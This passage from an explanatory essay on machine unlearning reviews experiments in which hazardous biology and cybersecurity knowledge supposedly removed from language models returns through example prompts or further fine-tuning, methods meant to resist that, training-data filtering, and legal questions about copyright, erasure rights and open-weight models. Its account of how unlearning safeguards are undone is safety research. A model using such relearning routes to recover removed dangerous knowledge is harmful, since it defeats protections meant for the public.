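None of these experiments tests the more ambitious part of the tiger example, in which a short definition lets a model work out things the prompt does not state. That is much harder than copying an answer from a passage. WMDP++ comes a little closer because its prompts included solved questions that did not answer the one being asked. In most cases, these examples did not restore the knowledge, and several models scored about 25% on the hazardous questions, no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues likewise found that solved examples did not restore knowledge in models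 whose overall performance had collapsed. Such failures are weak evidence against ununlearning, since a badly damaged model may be unable to use any prompt.

ELM on Zephyr was the main exception. Its score on hazardous questions rose from 27% to 56% when some ordinary biology questions with answers came first. Its score on boundary questions rose from 28% to 93% when other boundary questions came first, so most of the harmless knowledge that ELM seemed to have destroyed was still there.

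### Methods designed to last

Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for why further training reverses unlearning so easily. A model's activations on the forget set vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Standard unlearning mainly changes the activations along the few dominant directions, and further training often reverses more than 90% of the change there. They approximate the share recovered in direction $k$ as

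$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction, $T$ is the number of further training steps and $c$ is a positive constant. If the variance is ten times smaller, the same recovery takes ten times as many steps. They therefore exclude the dominant directions from the unlearning loss, so that training changes the others.

The best combination of methods tested reduced Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 64% to 23%, and further training raised it only to 26%. In cybersecurity, the score fell from 58% to 26% and then rose to 32%. The general knowledge score stayed within a point of the original. Much of the effect comes from an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the parameter updates. With CIR but without the new method, the score after further training was 30% in biology and 37% in cybersecurity.

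This is a large improvement on RMU and the best reply so far to the claim that unlearning only hides knowledge. But Xiao and colleagues did not test the method against adversarial prompts or compression. They also measured side effects mainly with MMLU, which can miss them. Zephyr lost only a point on MMLU but half its accuracy on the boundary questions.

Lee and colleagues first unlearn with an ordinary method, then train a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model copies the unlearned model's behaviour but not the knowledge still hidden in it. In some tests, it relearned the unlearned skill about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

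To save computation, developers can start training from a copy of the unlearned model with its parameters partly replaced by noise. More noise makes the result more robust but requires more training. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data but still needed 60–80% of the computation. Its main advantage is therefore that developers have to label only 0.01% of the training data.

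The results on WMDP were weaker. Gemma-2-2B resisted relearning better than before but lost nearly five points in general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little data. Companies often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, so unlearning first would take little extra compute.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

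Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and the stronger of two filters for material related to biological threats removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities and took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

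In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the difference was only about 30 times. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on the biology questions or other subjects they tested.

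They also tested the worry that a model ignorant of a dangerous subject will fail to recognise it. Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, though earlier studies had found the opposite for toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be because a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small share of the documents. That explanation is still a guess, but the refusal result counts against the broadest version of the worry.

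Filtering training data does not change models that developers have already trained, and it is difficult to judge how well companies do it. By August 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result, according to *Deep Ignorance*.

### Larger models and real attackers

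The unlearning and filtering experiments described here used models with at most about nine billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading systems. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They found that filtering became more effective as they used more computation, which is encouraging. But a much more capable model might also work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains, as Barez and colleagues fear. Experiments on models of this size are a poor test of that possibility.

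WMDP consists of questions chosen to be safe to publish. A model may score high without being able to guide someone through laboratory work, and it may still help with planning or troubleshooting if it scores low. None of these studies measured whether an unlearned model gave novices less help than the original.

Real attackers may also have more or fewer resources than the researchers did. Someone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands, so *Deep Ignorance* does not treat 10,000 steps as a large amount. Good training material may be harder to obtain. WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of this material an attacker would need.

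## What the criticisms mean for law and policy

Unlearning experiments mostly measure how well a model answers test questions, but a judge or regulator has to decide whether a company has complied with a particular rule. Only removal is likely to satisfy a rule about the data a company used, while suppression may be enough for a rule about what a system shows its users. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case for removal because the material itself is illegal, though Cooper and colleagues caution that removal may not be enough even in that case. It is harder to tell whether copyright, privacy and safety concerns call for removal or suppression.

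### Copyright and the Mickey Mouse problem

US copyright protects how an author or artist expressed something, but not the ideas or facts in the work. To decide whether a new picture infringes, courts ask whether its expression is "substantially similar" to the original's. The common tests are subjective, and no formula works for every genre. Copying a colour scheme might infringe one work but not another. A developer therefore can't write a program that identifies every output a court would find infringing, as complete suppression would require.

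A filter strict enough to block everything resembling Spiderman would probably also block other superheroes in red and blue. It would block parodies too, which may count as fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. The filter also has to recognise Spiderman, so a company that removed him from its image generator would probably still train the filter on pictures of him.

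Removing the original pictures may not be enough either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. Its training data contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, so it resembles a model retrained without them. But the data includes personal photographs that show Mickey Mouse, such as some from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a figure that Cooper and colleagues think a court could find substantially similar to Disney's. The photographers had licensed their own pictures, but presumably had no right to license the character.

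This single image doesn't show how often the model draws such things, but it shows that retraining without the protected originals offers no guarantee. The developer could also remove the photographs, and perhaps the Halloween costumes and the other cartoon mice, but most of that material infringes nothing. Even training on the originals may be lawful. In the cases that Cooper and colleagues consider most comparable, courts treated intermediate copies made to produce something new as fair use.

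### Did the work cause the output?

Retraining might seem more useful as evidence. An artist who sues over an output has to prove copying, and independent creation is a defence. The company could retrain its model without the artist's work, show that the new model still produces a similar picture, and argue that the work had not caused the output.

Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The remaining data may contain other copies of the work, or pictures based on it, like the photographs from Disney World. If a dataset contains ten near-identical copies of a drawing, leaving out any one of them would change very little, even though the drawing was the source of the output.

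The artist could instead try to show that the output changes once the work is removed, but even two models trained on identical data can respond differently to the same prompt. In principle, someone could train many models with the work and many without it, and compare how often each group produces the disputed picture. Few litigants could afford this for a large model, and it would not solve the problem of the hidden copies.

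### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR obliges a company to erase personal data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies. Under Article 12, the company has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. California's privacy regulations give a business 45 calendar days to respond, and another 45 if necessary. (Cooper and colleagues give the Californian limits in business days, which would be considerably longer.)

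A company can usually delete a database record in that time, but with a large model it would have to save up requests for the next scheduled retraining. Experts at a July 2025 meeting for data protection regulators thought this might not work, according to *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. Companies may hesitate to remove large amounts of data if that makes the next model worse, and as model families mature, developers may update an existing model instead of training a new one.

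The deadlines matter for models only if the right to erasure covers models, which remains unsettled. Gray and Smith take no position on whether personal information "exists within a model". The closest precedent that Cooper and colleagues offer concerns search engines. When Google granted requests to remove links from searches for a person's name, it refused to remove them on every version of its search engine worldwide, and France's data protection authority fined it €100,000. The European Court of Justice, in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), held that EU law required removal only on the versions for EU member states. Google also had to take measures, if necessary, to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions.

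Cooper and colleagues see output suppression as similar to what this ruling required, since Google had to hide the results but not necessarily delete the underlying data. The ruling offers limited support for that comparison, because the dispute was about geography and the court was not considering trained models. The phrase "seriously discourage" may help their case more, since it leaves room for a safeguard that determined users can get around. The court left national judges to decide whether Google's measures were good enough.

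Whether removal or suppression helps also depends on what a person wants from erasure. Someone who never consented to a company's use of their data gains little if the company only hides some outputs. Removal would address that complaint, even if the model could still infer things about the person from other people's data. Suppression is more relevant to someone who fears exposure, but it can require the company to keep the information the person wants gone. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could recognise copies and take them down.

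### Is privacy the easy case?

Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, whereas Cooper and colleagues find unlearning insufficient for privacy as well as for other uses. The two groups differ partly because they apply different standards. Barez and colleagues only compare privacy with other uses, and they concede that existing tests give only probabilistic guarantees of removal, while legal frameworks assume that a company either has or has not deleted something. Cooper and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether unlearning would make a company compliant and keep its model's outputs private.

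Critics also disagree about how easy it is to find the data to be removed. Barez and colleagues assume "specific, identifiable data points", but Cooper and colleagues imagine a person who wants their pictures removed from an image generator's training data. The developer has to find the pictures with imperfect tools, then decide whether to include family photographs and pictures where the person is in the background. The experts at the roundtable pointed out that text is no simpler, because people write the same address in many ways. Deletion laws tend to cover data with clear boundaries, such as everything linked to a user account, but developers don't usually organise training data like that.

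Barez and colleagues are probably right about a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' records and knows which records belong to which customer. The company can save a copy of the model before adding the records, then return to that copy and repeat only the fine-tuning, without the records it needs to remove. The experts at the roundtable recommended preparing for this by training a base model on safe material first, then adding the data most likely to need unlearning. Cooper and colleagues have the better argument about a model trained on text and pictures from the open web.

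### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator that finds a company collected data unlawfully may demand that it delete both the data and the model trained on it, a remedy called "algorithmic disgorgement." US copyright law also provides for the destruction of infringing material. Liu and colleagues hoped that unlearning could spare companies these remedies.

In *Forget Me Not?* (*Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that the choice between targeted unlearning and destroying the whole model should be proportionate to how far the company broke the rules and how much risk it created for people. They regard unlearning as a partial remedy, to be combined with collecting less data, restricting its uses, outside oversight, and differential privacy (training that limits how much a model can learn from any single record). They recommend filters for everyday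 safety. For legally significant deletion requests, they recommend exact unlearning methods, or approximate ones with a formal guarantee, because these leave a record that a company can defend in an audit.

The stronger methods are rarely available for large language models. The experts at the roundtable agreed that developers did not routinely use exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on filters. If a regulator ordered "targeted unlearning" of such a model today, the company would probably suppress the relevant outputs and keep most of what it had gained from the unlawful data. Hutson and colleagues themselves warn against letting incomplete technical fixes replace accountability.

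Destroying the model removes what it learned from the unlawful data, but also throws away what it learned from lawful data. Where the regulator can identify the unlawful data, ordering the company to retrain without it by a fixed date seems a better compromise than approximate unlearning. Retraining is expensive, but the company that broke the law would pay for it.

### What official reports now say about safety

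Safety policy has no close equivalent of the right to erasure because it is mainly concerned with what a model can do, not whose data it was trained on. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) presented unlearning as a way to help remove dangerous capabilities.

Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is more cautious. It describes unlearning as a targeted technique that can make models substantially safer, but warns that current algorithms can lack robustness and affect other capabilities. It also uses "suppress" and "remove" for the same methods within a few lines, so the distinction that Cooper and colleagues consider essential has not been fully adopted.

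More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) after a conference in May. It likewise says that unlearning makes models safer but less useful for some beneficial purposes, and that making it robust has been "a persistent challenge". It still calls for more research on unlearning, to keep knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons out of open-weight models and to stop image models from "nudifying" photographs of people. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI, also calls unlearning an important frontier but counts it among approaches that are "early-stage and technically demanding".

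This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the *Singapore Consensus*'s three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also co-wrote the paper by Barez and colleagues. Barez contributed to the *Consensus*, as did Katherine Lee and Matthew Jagielski, who co-wrote the paper by Cooper and colleagues. Official caution about unlearning therefore comes partly from its critics. These critics evidently still think the research is worth funding, even though they know its weaknesses well.

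### What developers do

There is little sign that AI developers rely on unlearning for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The safeguards it lists include security controls, monitoring, prompt filters and access limits, but not unlearning. This omission is weak evidence, because the summary gives each company only a few lines.

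The closest thing to an exception is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the same report, OpenAI used some techniques from a group that includes training against harmful modification, data filtering and defences against adversarial prompts. OpenAI also fine-tuned the models adversarially and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. The report does not specify which techniques OpenAI used, so gpt-oss cannot count as a case of a developer relying on unlearning.

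The roundtable is the most direct evidence on current practice, but it has limits. Only four outside researchers took part, and two of them, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, had co-written the critique by Cooper and colleagues. It took place more than a year ago. One participant objected to relying on filters, because users can get around them, and argued that what a model stores matters even if the model doesn't routinely output it.

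### Judging reasonable efforts

Cooper and colleagues advise judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts rather than expect perfect results. They would not expect a company that removed the required data and suppressed related outputs to face massive fines if its model later produced something similar. They also want researchers to test each method against a specific legal rule and to evaluate the whole system, including its filters, not just the model.

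Developers should test an unlearning method for the specific outcome the rule is meant to prevent. The experts at the roundtable gave the example of a method meant to prevent word-for-word copying, which a developer should test for such copying and not for summaries. If the aim is to protect someone's privacy, the developer should check whether the system still reveals facts about them in any wording.

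A standard of reasonable effort also gives companies a reason to choose easy tests, such as those without adversarial prompts. Cooper and colleagues partly anticipate this, as they expect regulators to judge suppression by how hard the information is to extract afterwards, for instance through red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

The "algorithm card" that Liu and colleagues propose could help if it becomes a standard document accompanying each unlearning method. A regulator would want it to state what the method targets, whether it removes that target or suppresses it, which attacks the developer tried, and which other abilities the model lost. If the card left out the last two, a company could report only a low score on hazardous questions.

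Cooper and colleagues also tell policymakers that machine unlearning is unlikely to improve significantly soon. Xiao and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that this forecast was too pessimistic about safety. The legal advice still holds, because a model's resistance to further training doesn't prove that a company has deleted anyone's data.

### Models that nobody can recall

Reasonable effort is hardest to define for open-weight models. The advice to evaluate the whole system assumes that one company controls it, which is no longer true once anyone can download the model.

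A developer also can't take back a released model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove it, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. This is a problem for the right to erasure as well as for safety. If a deletion request arrives after release, the developer can unlearn the data and publish a new version, but can't make anyone stop using the old one. A regulator could reasonably require the developer to publish the new version and perhaps notify the hosting sites, but little else.

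A developer's main chance to deal with dangerous knowledge in a model comes before release. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore recommends that developers first retrain their own models for harmful purposes to see what an attacker could recover, and reports that this is still uncommon. It describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove afterwards. If someone modifies a released model and causes harm with it, it is still unclear whether the original developer, the person who modified it or the site that hosted it should be accountable.
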